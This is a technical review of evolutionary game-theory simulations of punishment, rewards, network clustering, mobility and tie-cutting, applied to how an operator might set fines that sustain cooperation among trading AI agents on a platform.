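The payoffs in this model help explain why the punishers do better against defectors. The table counts the sanctions in all five groups an agent belongs to.

| | Sanctions a defector receives | Sanctions an adjacent punisher pays for |
|---|---|---|
| One defector inside a cluster of punishers | 20 | 2 |
| Straight border between the two | 7 | 7 |
| One punisher surrounded by defectors | 2 | 20 |

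Clustering makes punishment worthwhile at values of F and E that would otherwise make it a losing strategy. A defector that has broken into a cluster meets four punishers in each of its five groups, so it receives 20 sanctions. Each of its immediate neighbours shares only two groups with it and so sanctions it only twice. A lone punisher among defectors must impose 20 sanctions itself, while each neighbouring defector receives only two. This is why punishers do so badly in the first few rounds, when the strategies are still mixed.

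In the run described above, F and E were both 0.025. (Helbing and colleagues report 0.1 for each, which they divide by the four neighbours. All figures for F and E here are for a single sanction.) A defector inside a cluster of non-punishing cooperators earns 17.6 and its neighbours earn 15.24, so they tend to copy it. If the neighbours are punishers, the defector earns 17.1 and they earn 15.19, which reduces its lead from 2.36 to 1.91. When the defector is compared with one of these neighbours, the chance that it copies the neighbour is 2.1% rather than 0.9%. Punishers don't stop the intruder, but they reverse more intrusions than non-punishing cooperators do.

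On a straight border, by contrast, a cooperator earns 10.84 and the defector facing it earns 6.16, without any fines. In general, the cooperator earns 2.2r − 5 more than the defector, so it is ahead whenever r exceeds about 2.3. Defectors gain ground mainly where borders are ragged or where one of them gets inside a cluster of cooperators.

### How large the fine has to be

In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues reduced the game to cooperators, defectors and one type of punisher, which either cooperates or defects, on lattices of up to nine million agents. Without punishment, cooperators on these lattices survive only if r is above 3.74, and eliminate defectors only if it is above 5.49.

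With r = 3.8 and E = 0.025, punishing cooperators on the lattice eliminated both other strategies once F reached about 0.08, although only a third of the agents were punishers at the start. In a well-mixed population that began with half punishers and half defectors, punishers would need F to exceed 0.145 to start growing, even with no free-riders to compete with. So the lattice lowers the fine needed when punishers start out scarce. Once everyone punishes, it has no such advantage, because even a well-mixed population of punishers could keep out a single defector with F = 0.06, since the defector saves 0.24 in each group and receives four fines.

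Punishers still won at higher E if the fine, F, was large enough. When E was below about 0.16, there was also a range of intermediate fines at which punishers replaced the free-riders but coexisted with some defectors. The free-riders disappeared suddenly as F crossed a threshold, while the defectors declined gradually as F rose further. Once F was high enough to remove all the defectors, raising it further brought no benefit.

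The warning in the paper's title applies to the other version, in which the punishers are defectors. These agents can survive only by exploiting cooperators, but they also help cooperators by fining ordinary defectors. This works only if sanctioning costs very little, with E below about 0.024. It also fails if fines are too high, because punishing defectors fine each other. With E = 0.0025, ordinary defectors came back once F exceeded 0.54, and above 0.97 the punishing defectors were gone and the outcome was the same as with no punishment. An AI agent that reports its rivals for cheating while cheating itself would be a punishing defector, so harsher penalties might reduce cooperation on a platform that relies on complaints. In these simulations, higher fines have no such drawback when the punishers are cooperators.

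Neither paper tests whether punishing costs each agent less when it has fewer neighbours. Helbing and colleagues found that punishers could displace free-riders in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25, and on random graphs where every agent had four neighbours. But they divide both the fine and its cost by the number of other agents in the group, so a punisher whose partners all defect pays the same amount in a group of 25 as in a group of five. If each sanction had a fixed cost, the punisher would pay six times as much in the larger group, for 24 sanctions instead of four. The result therefore shows that punishers can survive in fairly large neighbourhoods if the total cost of punishing doesn't grow with the number of neighbours, but an operator would want to know whether it does.

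### Punishing only where defectors are spreading

In the models so far, punishers fine every defector they meet. Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, let the amount of punishment vary. Their lattice starts with only cooperators and defectors. Fines rise only when a defector converts a cooperator. Every other cooperator in the groups that the convert belonged to then raises the fine it imposes by one step. If defectors fail to spread, cooperators lower their fines by one step every second round.

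As a result, punishers appear only along the borders between cooperators and defectors, and they stop punishing when the border is quiet. Perc and Szolnoki compared them with steady punishers, whose fine always stays at one step, in three settings:

| r | Cost relative to fine | Steady punishers | Adaptive punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | equal | Defectors take over | Cooperators take over |
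| 1.7 | half | Endless cycle of punishers, free-riders and defectors | Cooperators take over |
| 4.5 | double | Punishers die out, free-riders and defectors remain | Cooperators take over |

Perc and Szolnoki started the first case from a ragged border and left out the free-riders to give the steady punishers a better chance. At r = 2.8, cooperators on a straight border lead by 1.16 without any fines, so they only have to keep the border straight. Steady punishers that jut out into the defectors' territory can't do this because, with equal F and E, they lose far more by punishing than any one defector loses in fines. Adaptive punishers fined heavily for a short time, straightened the border and then stopped fining.

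In the second case, steady punishers beat defectors, defectors beat free-riders and free-riders beat punishers, so all three survived. Adaptive punishment broke this cycle because a smooth border protected the cooperators that didn't need to punish.

Perc and Szolnoki describe the population's spending on sanctions as negligible. This is plausible once the defectors have gone, but the paper gives no total for the period before that. The comparison also doesn't hold budgets equal, because an adaptive punisher that has seen three conversions fines at three times the steady rate and pays three times as much. The steps are also large, since in the first setting one step means a fine of 1.85 per sanction, when a defector saves only 0.44 in each group by not contributing.

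Adaptive punishment works less well when sanctions are expensive. If a sanction costs as much as the fine, cooperators can't survive below r = 2.48, whatever the step size. If it costs twice as much, they need r = 3.74 to survive, the same as without punishment, but they can still eliminate defectors from r = 3.99 rather than 5.49. Agents in Ng and Shen's market pay a third of the fine, less than in either case. To punish adaptively, they would also need to know when a partner had stopped cooperating because it was copying a defector, and a platform may not reveal that.

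### Punishing defectors further away

An operator could also let agents sanction defectors they don't deal with. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) places agents on a square lattice where each has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals. In one version, punishers fine defectors among those eight. In the other, they fine only defectors among the sixteen agents in the next ring out. Only the sanction graph differs between the two versions. F and E are not divided by the number of neighbours, so an agent that can punish more defectors loses more payoff by doing so.

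In the harder of their two settings, the game is the donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. With F = 0.2, the outcomes depended heavily on E:

| Cost of a sanction | Fining direct neighbours | Fining the next ring |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Punishers and defectors coexist | Everyone cooperates |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | Less cooperation than with the next ring | More cooperation |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Some cooperation survives | No cooperation |
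| Above 0.15 | No cooperation | No cooperation |

The geometry of a border accounts for much of this. A punisher on a straight border has three defectors among its direct neighbours and seven in the next ring. A punisher in the second row has no defectors next to it but five in the next ring. Fining at a distance therefore more than doubles the fines on each defector at the border, because it also brings in the second row of punishers. If sanctions cost almost nothing, the extra fines help. If they are expensive, punishers pay for many fines on defectors deep inside defector territory, who have no cooperator close enough to copy.

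Of the peer punishment studies here, only Wen and colleagues recorded punishers' actual costs while strategies were still changing. With E = 0.01, fining the next ring increased the penalties on defectors without raising each punisher's total cost much. With E = 0.11, punishers' costs rose, but the fines on defectors at the border increased little. They report how these amounts were distributed among agents, not the population total.

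Raising the fine could also reduce cooperation. With E = 0.03, fining the next ring supported cooperation at F = 0.1, but as the fine rose, free-riders replaced the punishers and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation returned only when F exceeded 0.58, and defection disappeared only when F reached 0.66. Fining direct neighbours instead eliminated defection at F = 0.26, not far above the 0.2 that the formula for pairwise comparison requires when an outsider pays.

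This is some evidence for having AI agents that pay for their own sanctions punish only the agents they deal with. At this fine, punishing at a distance was better only when a sanction cost less than about 4% of what an agent earned from one cooperating partner. In Ng and Shen's market, a sanction costs 50% of that amount (1 out of 2). However, the next ring is both further away and twice as large, so the study doesn't show what would happen if punishers could reach sixteen direct partners instead of eight.

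### Doubling the fine in cooperative groups

In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) simulate a lattice of cooperators, defectors and two kinds of punisher. Conventional punishers always impose the same fine at the same cost. "Norm-responsive" punishers double both the fine and its cost in any group where at least half the members cooperate. A norm-responsive punisher in five groups can therefore impose the double fine in some of them and the single fine in the others.

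The main comparison uses r = 2.5 and E = 0.4 on lattices of 1,200 by 1,200 agents, with 30 runs of 100,000 rounds for each value of the fine, F. Defectors stopped dominating the population when F reached about 0.46. Lee and colleagues report this as a saving of about 15% over what their abstract calls uniform enforcement.

The 15% figure comes from a comparison with the opposite rule, in which the norm-responsive punishers double their fines where fewer than half the group cooperates. Under that rule, F had to be about 0.54, and 0.46 is 15% lower. Lee and colleagues report no separate run with only conventional punishers. However, conventional punishers were also present under the opposite rule, and they, rather than the norm-responsive punishers, drove out the defectors at 0.54, so the fine needed with conventional punishers alone is probably close to that.

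Counting sanctions on a straight border supports the same conclusion. The last column shows the total payoff punishers give up per agent's length of border, including the second row.

| Punishers | Fines on the defector at the border | Cost to the punisher facing it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 7F | 7E | 8E |
| Double in cooperative groups | 11F | 10E | 12E |
| Double in uncooperative groups | 10F | 11E | 12E |

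Under the first rule, fines and costs fall equally on the two sides. Doubling in cooperative groups favours the punisher, because the groups on its side of the border contain many punishers and few defectors. Doubling in uncooperative groups favours the defector. At F = 0.46, the norm-responsive punisher gains 1.06 on the defector opposite. At F = 0.54, a conventional punisher gains 0.98. If punishers need a lead of about 1 to advance, uniform enforcement would need a fine of about 0.54, and the reported 15% would be roughly right after all.

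The 15% reduction is in the basic fine, which norm-responsive punishers double only in the groups where they use it most effectively. At the threshold, their fine in those groups is 0.92. The punishers don't necessarily spend less. The last column suggests that, at the same E, they spend 50% more than conventional punishers for each stretch of border. Whether their total spending is lower depends on how much sooner the defectors disappear, and Lee and colleagues don't report that total. They conclude that such rules could reduce enforcement costs by 15%, but their measurements don't establish this.

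The gap also varied, from 10% to 20% across the fines and costs tested. When the lattice started as uniform blocks of 20 by 20 agents instead of a random mixture, the opposite rule needed only 0.51. With r = 2.5 and E above about 0.7, defectors took over under both rules.

All of these fines are far higher than needed to deter an agent that works out its own best move. With r = 2.5, a defector saves 0.5 in each group, so four punishing partners could make defection unprofitable with fines of just over 0.125 each. An operator of such agents could therefore ignore most of this section's thresholds.

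### An outside payer that spends locally

*Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies*, by Han, Lynch and colleagues, simulates a lattice of 10,000 agents in which an outside payer rewards cooperators instead of fining defectors, and measures the payer's total spending. Two cooperators earn 1 each when they interact, a defector earns 1.8 from a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. After each round, every agent copies its highest-earning neighbour.

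Under the global scheme, the payer rewards every cooperator as long as the share of cooperators is no higher than a set cut-off. With cut-offs of 25%, 50% and 75%, cooperation repeatedly rose until the payments stopped, then fell until they started again. Only a cut-off close to 100% led to full cooperation.

Under the local scheme, the payer rewards a cooperator only if at most a set number of its four neighbours also cooperate. With a limit of one or two, cooperation settled at a steady level and the payer had to keep paying every round. With a limit of three or four, everyone ended up cooperating. A limit of four rewards every cooperator, while a limit of three excludes those with no defecting neighbour and cost significantly less in total.

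It did so even though each reward had to be larger. A defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 7.2, and each of those cooperators earns 3 from its other neighbours, so the defector will copy a cooperator only if that cooperator's reward is more than 4.2. This is enough if the payer rewards every cooperator. If it rewards only cooperators at a border, rewards between 4.2 and 5.2 lead to a cycle, so each reward must be at least 5.2. Han and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when agents copy less reliably.

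The cycles should appear with fines too because, as in the formulas, rewarding every cooperator has the same effect on who copies whom as fining every defector the same amount. If its agents behave like the simulated ones, an operator that stops enforcing once three quarters of them cooperate can expect the defectors to come back.

The saving from acting locally probably doesn't carry over in full from rewarding cooperators to fining defectors. As cooperation spreads, most cooperators have only cooperating neighbours, so not rewarding them saves a great deal of money. The equivalent for fines would be to skip defectors that have only defecting neighbours. At a random start with half the agents cooperating, that is one defector in sixteen. The share rises while defectors form large clusters, but towards the end almost every remaining defector has a cooperator next to it, so the operator has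 to fine nearly all of them with or without local targeting. Fining also gets cheaper as defectors disappear, which leaves less for local targeting to save.

Local schemes also need more information, because they depend on the behaviour of every neighbourhood, whereas the cut-off in the global scheme depends only on the overall share of cooperators. Han and colleagues also tested two schemes that pay each cooperator just enough to overtake its best-earning neighbours, which requires knowing what every agent earns. A follow-up study, *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (2019), explicitly leaves out the cost of gathering information about neighbourhoods. A software platform that already logs every deal could probably gather this information cheaply, but if agents deal with each other privately, gathering it might well cost more than the rewards.

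### The cheapest scheme and the best one

In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen and colleagues repeated Han and colleagues' simulations and measured welfare as the agents' total payoff minus the payer's spending. They considered only rewards that brought cooperation above 90%. With the local scheme and a limit of three, the cheapest reward was about 2.6 per cooperator, but welfare was highest at 3.0. They found a similar gap with a limit of four. Under the global scheme with a cut-off of 100%, however, the cheapest reward also gave the highest welfare, unless agents received more than the payer spent.

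These figures come from averages over ten runs of 50 rounds each. Nguyen and colleagues show cost and welfare only on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers can't tell how much welfare an operator would lose by choosing the cheapest reward.

The gap is likely to be different for fines. When a payer gives an agent a reward of 1, the agent gains what the payer loses, so the payment itself leaves welfare unchanged and the best reward is the one that produces the most valuable cooperation. A fine of 1 takes 1 from the defector, and if it also costs the payer 1 to impose, welfare falls by 2 while the payer's budget falls by only 1. This should bring the best fine closer to the cheapest one. If the platform redistributes the credits it confiscates, the defector's loss is someone else's gain, so only the administrative cost reduces welfare.

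*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on fines. It simulates four strategies on a square lattice: cooperators, defectors, agents that give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, and agents that do so to reward cooperators. An outside institution could fine any combination of the last three. Fining defectors was the only policy that worked consistently. Fining the agents that punished or rewarded others undermined their efforts and reduced both cooperation and welfare. A platform that treats agents' own sanctions as misconduct, in order to prevent vigilantism, could have the same effect.

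Peer punishment raised cooperation the most in this model, but peer rewards raised welfare more, because each sanction lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. The institution could raise both cooperation and welfare considerably by paying the agents that punished or rewarded others. Paying ordinary cooperators had little effect. An operator could therefore leave sanctioning to an agent's neighbours and reimburse them for it. This would remove the advantage of free-riding, but it would also give agents a reason to make false accusations, which the model leaves out.

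## What clustering and movement do to the saving

On most of the lattices in these simulations, an agent's neighbours are never neighbours of each other, and agents never move. AI agents on a platform will usually break both assumptions, because two of an agent's suppliers may well trade with each other, and agents join and leave.

### An exact condition for any graph

The threshold c − b/k comes from pair approximation, which assumes that a cooperator and a defector competing for an empty place have separate sets of other neighbours. It leaves out the case where the two are also neighbours of each other, so that the three places form a triangle and the cooperator gives b to its rival.

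*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives an exact condition for death-birth updating on any graph, including graphs with triangles, as long as payoffs affect copying only slightly. It traces each agent's strategy back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to that neighbour's neighbour, and so on, so an agent's line of descent follows a random path through the graph. The coalescence time of two agents is the average number of steps until their lines meet at a common ancestor, when one of the two lines, chosen at random, moves at each step. If payoffs make no difference, it also equals the expected time that the two agents spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over, so agents with a short coalescence time usually have the same strategy.

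Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times between the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. (The walk starts at each agent with a probability proportional to its number of neighbours.) If t₃ is larger than t₁, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

Competitors for an empty place are two steps apart. The cost of cooperating puts a cooperator at a disadvantage only while its competitor defects, and t₂ measures how often that happens. The benefit helps the cooperator only if its own neighbours, one step away, cooperate more often than its competitor's neighbours, three steps away, and t₃ − t₁ measures that difference.

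The paper doesn't include fines, but they are easy to add. Its payoffs are averages over an agent's partners, so a fine of F per interaction lowers every defector's payoff by F, however many partners it has. Adding F to every payoff then reduces the cost of cooperating to c − F, as it did on regular graphs, so the fine has to exceed c − b(t₃ − t₁)/t₂.

Four agents in a row, A–B–C–D, are enough to show the calculation. Let x be the coalescence time of two agents two places apart, such as A and C.

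- For A and B, it is 1 + x/4. After one step the lines have met, unless B's line moved to C, which happens a quarter of the time.
- For B and C, it is 1 + x/2, by the same reasoning.
- For A and D, it is 1 + x, because any step leaves the lines two places apart.
- For A and C, one step leads to B and C half the time, to A and B a quarter of the time, and to A and D a quarter of the time. So x = 1 + (1 + x/2)/2 + (1 + x/4)/4 + (1 + x)/4, which gives x = 32/7.

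Averaging over all walks gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21. The threshold is 32/(61 − 53) = 4, although these agents have only 1.5 neighbours on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, the fine must exceed 0.25. Adding edges to the row raises it:

| Four agents | b/c needed without fines | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| In a row | 4 | 0.25 |
| Row plus A–D, making a ring | No ratio is enough | 1.00 |
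| Row plus A–C, making a triangle | No ratio is enough | 1.44 |
| All connected | No ratio is enough | 2.00 |

The ring and the graph with a triangle both have four edges, but the graph with the triangle needs a larger fine. Its agents also have unequal numbers of neighbours, so clustering may not be the only cause.

On a regular graph of N agents, clustering makes no difference. The exact condition is b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which depends only on N and the number of neighbours, k. A random walk needs three steps to return to its start around a triangle, so triangles first affect t₄, which the condition doesn't use. The square and kagomé lattices therefore need the same fine if they have the same number of agents.

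This formula also fills a gap left by the large-population formulas. For a regular graph of eighteen agents, the size of Ng and Shen's market, the fines are:

| Neighbours | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine must exceed | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

Going from eight neighbours to three would cut the necessary fine by almost three quarters, but only if agents copy strategies by death-birth updating and selection is weak. Ng and Shen's agents can already impose a fine of 3.

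### Triangles and close partners on uneven graphs

When agents have different numbers of neighbours, triangles can also help. In a star, where every other agent deals only with the hub, no b/c is high enough for cooperation. Linking the outer agents in pairs turns the star into a set of triangles that share the hub, and cooperation becomes possible when b/c exceeds 8. With b = 3 and c = 1, the necessary fine falls from 1 to about 0.63, even though the graph has more edges.

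*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* also reports thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 agents. Cooperation was possible without fines on 71% of them. It became harder as the average number of neighbours rose, but thresholds varied widely among graphs with the same average. Some small graphs have different thresholds even though their agents have the same numbers of neighbours, so an operator can't work out the fine it needs from sparsity alone.

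A strong tie between two agents helps most. Suppose each agent has ten partners but does half its business with one of them and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. By the paper's formula for large populations, the threshold for b/c is 3.6 instead of 10, and the fine falls from 0.70 to 0.17. The operator wouldn't have to forbid any deals, so agents would lose less trade than if it cut them to four partners. In this model, though, agents must also copy their main partner half the time.

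Simulations with fitness costs of up to 2.5% match the exact condition closely. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns that the critical ratio alone is not enough to compare how well two graphs support the emergence of cooperation. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) applies the method to agents that compare themselves with others, and *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies it to games that change over time.

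### Shared neighbours as witnesses and as shelter

These fines assume an outside body that catches every defector. If neighbours have to do the catching, triangles matter even on a regular graph.

Suppose agents can see deals between any two of their partners. On the square lattice, two agents that deal with each other have no partner in common, so only the victim can notice a defection. On the kagomé lattice, every edge belongs to one triangle, so one witness can notice it too. If each agent independently notices a defection with probability 0.6, the share that nobody notices is 40% on the square lattice and 16% on the kagomé lattice.

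However, both enforcers notice the same defection 36% of the time, and both will pay to punish it unless they coordinate. The average number of fines per defection doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, while the share of defections that lead to any fine rises only from 60% to 84%. Fines half as large could deter an agent that works out its own best move. But smaller fines save the enforcers nothing if each sanction has a flat cost, and the enforcers pay twice as much for as long as the defections continue.

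Clustering also protects small groups, whatever their strategy. Three cooperators in a triangle on the kagomé lattice have two cooperating partners each, so with b = 3 and c = 1 each earns 2. On the square lattice, cooperators need a block of four for each to earn 2. In a row of three, the two at the ends earn −1.

Defectors can shelter from fines in the same way. Suppose each cooperating neighbour fines a defector once per round, and a defector that switched to cooperating would pay c to each of its four neighbours. A lone defector receives four fines, so each fine must exceed c to make switching worthwhile. In a triangle of three defectors, each receives only two fines, so the fine must exceed 2c. Three defectors in a row on the square lattice are easier to break up, because the two at the ends receive three fines each and start cooperating once the fine exceeds 4c/3.

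The literature seems to lack simulations that vary clustering at a fixed degree when sanctioning lowers the sanctioner's own payoff, so it is unclear which of these effects is larger. *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players* (Meloni, Buscarino and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier findings that, without punishment, high clustering promotes cooperation among agents that don't move. Those findings don't contradict the exact condition, because it covers only weak selection.

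The closest model with punishment, from *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2016), varies the number of neighbours and the rate of movement. It simulates 1,000 agents on small-world networks, where most ties are local and a few are long-distance. After two agents interact, an uninvolved third agent can punish either of them, with the same F = 3 and E = 1 as in Ng and Shen's market. Some agents are opportunists, which cooperate only if their neighbours have a reputation for punishing defectors.

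Third-party punishment of defectors became established only when agents had few neighbours and rarely swapped places. Clusters of punishers made the opportunists around them cooperate, and earned more as a result. Punishing was therefore in the punishers' own interest only while they stayed near those opportunists.

### Random movement

In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon simulate a square lattice with some empty sites. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.4 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. After each round, every agent copies its highest-earning neighbour. Each agent then picks an adjacent site at random and, if the site is empty, moves there with probability m.

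With 70% of sites occupied, cooperators died out once m exceeded about 0.33. But a little movement helped: about 20% of agents ended up cooperating when nobody moved, and more did at m = 0.1. The order of events also mattered. When agents moved before copying and only 24% of sites were occupied, faster movement turned a population of defectors into one of cooperators.

*Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008) explains that random movement has opposing effects. It increases the effective number of neighbours and can break up clusters of cooperators, both of which favour defectors. It also reduces competition between neighbours, which favours cooperators. Under the formulas, fast-moving agents with four neighbours will need fines closer to those for a well-mixed population.

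Meloni and colleagues put 1,000 agents on a continuous plane, where each interacts with everyone within a distance of 1. All agents move at the same speed v and choose a new direction at random every round. With about four neighbours each and a temptation to defect of 1.1, every run ended in full cooperation at low speeds. The share of runs that did so fell as speed rose and reached zero near v = 0.05. At speeds above about 0.1, cooperation never survived, whatever the temptation.

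Agents move in random directions, so they drift apart slowly. Two neighbours take very roughly 1/(2v²) rounds to separate by a distance of 1, which is 5,000 rounds at v = 0.01 and 200 at v = 0.05. So cooperation in this model disappeared while agents still kept the same neighbours for hundreds of rounds.

Density also mattered. At v = 0.01, cooperation did best with an average of about 3 to 9 neighbours and never took over with about 22. With too few neighbours, cooperators couldn't form clusters. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) likewise describes a minimum density for cooperators to survive when agents move.

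Other simulations also find that cooperation peaks at an intermediate speed. *Evolution of Cooperation among Mobile Agents* (2010) reports this for pairwise games, and the review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) reports it for group games. In Meloni and colleagues' model, even slow movement prevented cooperators and defectors from coexisting, so only one of the two remained, though the population took longer to settle than when nobody moved. Slow movement could therefore remove the last pockets of defectors for an operator that pays for fines.

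Agents that learn from their own rewards may react differently. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), cooperation depended only weakly on movement when agents knew nothing about their neighbours, and was lowest when they hardly moved.

The graph can also change because new agents inherit old contacts. In *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (2011), a newcomer copies an existing agent's strategy and inherits each of that agent's connections with probability q. In a large population of N agents whose strategies rarely change at random, the b/c needed for cooperation is 15.8 when N(1 − q) is 0.1, 2.3 when it is 1, and 1.1 when it is 10. This also holds under birth-death updating, where a fixed regular graph does not help cooperation. An operator that clones its highest-earning agent should probably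 not copy that agent's contact list, because if the agent is a defector, its clone could exploit the same contacts from the start.

Changing the graph may also save time. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) finds that cooperators are more likely to take over on changing networks than on static ones, and tend to do so sooner. If that is also true with fines, the operator would pay for the fines over fewer rounds.

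### Leaving before the fine arrives

A defector that moves on can also escape its fine. Suppose an agent gains 1 by defecting, the fine arrives some rounds later, and each round there is a fixed chance that the agent has moved out of the enforcer's reach. The fine then has to be larger to make up for the cases where it never arrives:

| Chance of leaving each round | Fine after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
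|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.69 | 8.23 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 5.95 | 1,253 |

These figures assume that agents leave at random. If a defector can choose to leave just before the fine arrives, no fine will deter it. Vainstein and colleagues cite earlier models in which mobile defectors invaded populations of reciprocators by moving on to new victims before anyone could retaliate.

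Movement also weakens the motive to punish. The review *Punishment* notes that researchers often assume a punisher benefits because the target changes its behaviour. The punisher loses that benefit if the target leaves. With Ng and Shen's figures, a sanction lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and a reformed partner raises it by 3 per round. If one sanction in twenty reforms a partner for good, the punisher gains on average only if the partner's chance of leaving is below about 13% per round. Otherwise, most of the benefit goes to the target's next partners, who free-ride on the punisher.

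Punishers can move too. *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games* (Cong, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) simulates a lattice with half its sites empty, where each agent has up to eight neighbours. A punisher fines every defector in its group if the number of defectors is at or below a set limit. Above that limit, it moves to an empty site without fining anyone.

When sanctions were cheap, punishers generally did best by always staying to punish. When a sanction cost 70% of the fine, an intermediate limit on how many defectors a punisher would tolerate before leaving worked best, because punishers avoided the groups where they would have had to pay for the most fines. Punishers that left after meeting a single defector did badly against defectors, however much sanctions cost. In a harsh setting with r = 2, defectors took over regardless of the size and cost of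 the fine. Leaving can therefore save a punisher money, but some punishers still have to stay and fine defectors.

### Moving towards better partners

Agents that choose where to go can re-create the clusters that random movement destroys. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* explains that random migration makes groups more alike, while selective migration brings cooperators together.

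In Helbing and Yu's 2009 model of success-driven migration, an agent checks every empty site within a set distance and moves to the one where it would earn most. It then copies its best-performing neighbour. Cooperation can emerge even when agents sometimes behave at random. *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* points out that the model ignores the cost of checking the sites. An agent that can move up to five sites in any direction, diagonals included, has as many as 120 to check. For AI agents, this would mean knowing how up to 120 potential groups of partners behave, so monitoring could easily cost more than the fines it saves.

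*Moving Away from Nasty Encounters* tests a simpler rule, in which agents decide whether to leave based only on the outcome of their last interaction. In *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration* (Cong, Wu and colleagues, 2012), agents instead leave neighbourhoods with poor reputations. This promoted cooperation when the population was fairly dense and the temptation to defect was not too large, and cooperation was higher when agents reacted more strongly to reputation. But in the experiments with people in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, letting participants move short distances didn't raise cooperation.

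Success-driven movement only partly replaces fines because defectors also look for good neighbourhoods. A cooperator that leaves a defector deprives it of b without any enforcement, but the defector can follow.

### Cutting ties instead of fining

An agent that can cut a single tie can drop a defector and keep its good partners. On a fixed graph, an agent that refuses to deal with a defector permanently loses that trade, but if it can form new ties, the loss lasts only until it finds a replacement.

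Whether cutting the tie is cheaper than fining depends on how many fines it takes to reform the defector. With b = 3, c = 1 and a sanction that costs 1, a cooperator loses 2 in each round without a partner. If one fine reforms the defector, fining costs 1, which is less than one round without a partner. If it takes three fines, the cooperator pays 1 for the first, then loses 4 in each of the next two rounds because it pays for another fine and earns −1 instead of 2. The total is 9, so cutting the tie is cheaper if the cooperator finds a cooperative replacement within four rounds.

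Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents can learn to do this. Two agents played a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 for 200,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Each agent used one neural network to decide whether to cooperate and another to decide whether to connect. They played only if both chose to connect, and otherwise earned nothing.

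When one agent always cooperated and neither could disconnect, the other learned to exploit it. When they could disconnect before every round, cooperation emerged, dipped after about 100,000 episodes and then recovered. By the end, the agent that always cooperated chose to connect 63.4% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 39.9% of the time after its partner had defected. When they could disconnect only every second round, cooperation collapsed. The agent that always cooperated had learned to avoid its partner almost regardless of what the partner did, connecting 32.7% of the time after cooperation and 28.5% after defection.

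Taken at face value, even the first pair of rates would not deter a defector. An agent whose partner connected at those rates would earn about 0.63 per round by always cooperating and 0.80 by always defecting. The rates are averages over fifteen training runs, so they probably mix runs where ostracism was strict with runs where it was not.

Ostracism also needs some cooperation to start from. When both agents learned everything from scratch, they ended up defecting. Cooperation also failed when Ueshima and colleagues programmed one agent to connect only after its partner had cooperated, because that agent could still defect. Reciprocity mattered more than ostracism. If one agent used tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move, most runs led to cooperation even when the agents couldn't disconnect.

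With only two agents, a defector that loses its partner has nobody else to exploit. On a large platform it could find a new victim in the next round and lose almost nothing, so cutting ties penalizes it only if potential partners can find out what it did. In an experiment with people in *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014), about 80% cooperated in the final round when this information was free and 35% when it was expensive. People also seem to treat leaving as an alternative to punishing. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, those who thought others could easily switch partners paid less to punish.

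### How long agents have to stay

In most of these models, a sparse graph lowers the cost of sanctions only if agents stay beside their neighbours for longer than it takes to detect a defection, impose the fine and change strategy in response. Changing strategy may well be the slowest step. Vainstein and colleagues' agents copy their best neighbour every round, and cooperation survived increasing movement until each agent was moving about once every ten rounds. Meloni and colleagues' agents compare themselves with one random neighbour and often don't copy it even if it earns more. Their cooperation broke down even when neighbours stayed together for roughly 200 rounds. The models differ in other ways too, but slower learners would probably need more time together.

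If an operator takes a week to settle a complaint and updates its agents once a month, reassigning partners every day would remove most of the benefit of a sparse graph. Keeping partners together for several months would be safer, with occasional changes to break up groups of defectors.

The operator could also hold a deposit from each agent and deduct fines from it after the agent has moved on. Detection could then be slow without weakening the deterrent, as long as a defector can't withdraw its deposit and return under a new identity before the complaint is settled. A deposit wouldn't keep cooperators together, though, so agents that copy their neighbours would still need fines close to those for a well-mixed population.

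## What unequal agents do to the saving

Most of the models so far give every agent the same number of neighbours, the same payoffs and the same power to punish. On a real platform, a popular supplier or a coordinating agent may deal with hundreds of others, while most agents deal with only a few. Some agents will also gain more than others by cheating, or have more power to punish.

### Why hubs help, and how a connection charge stops them

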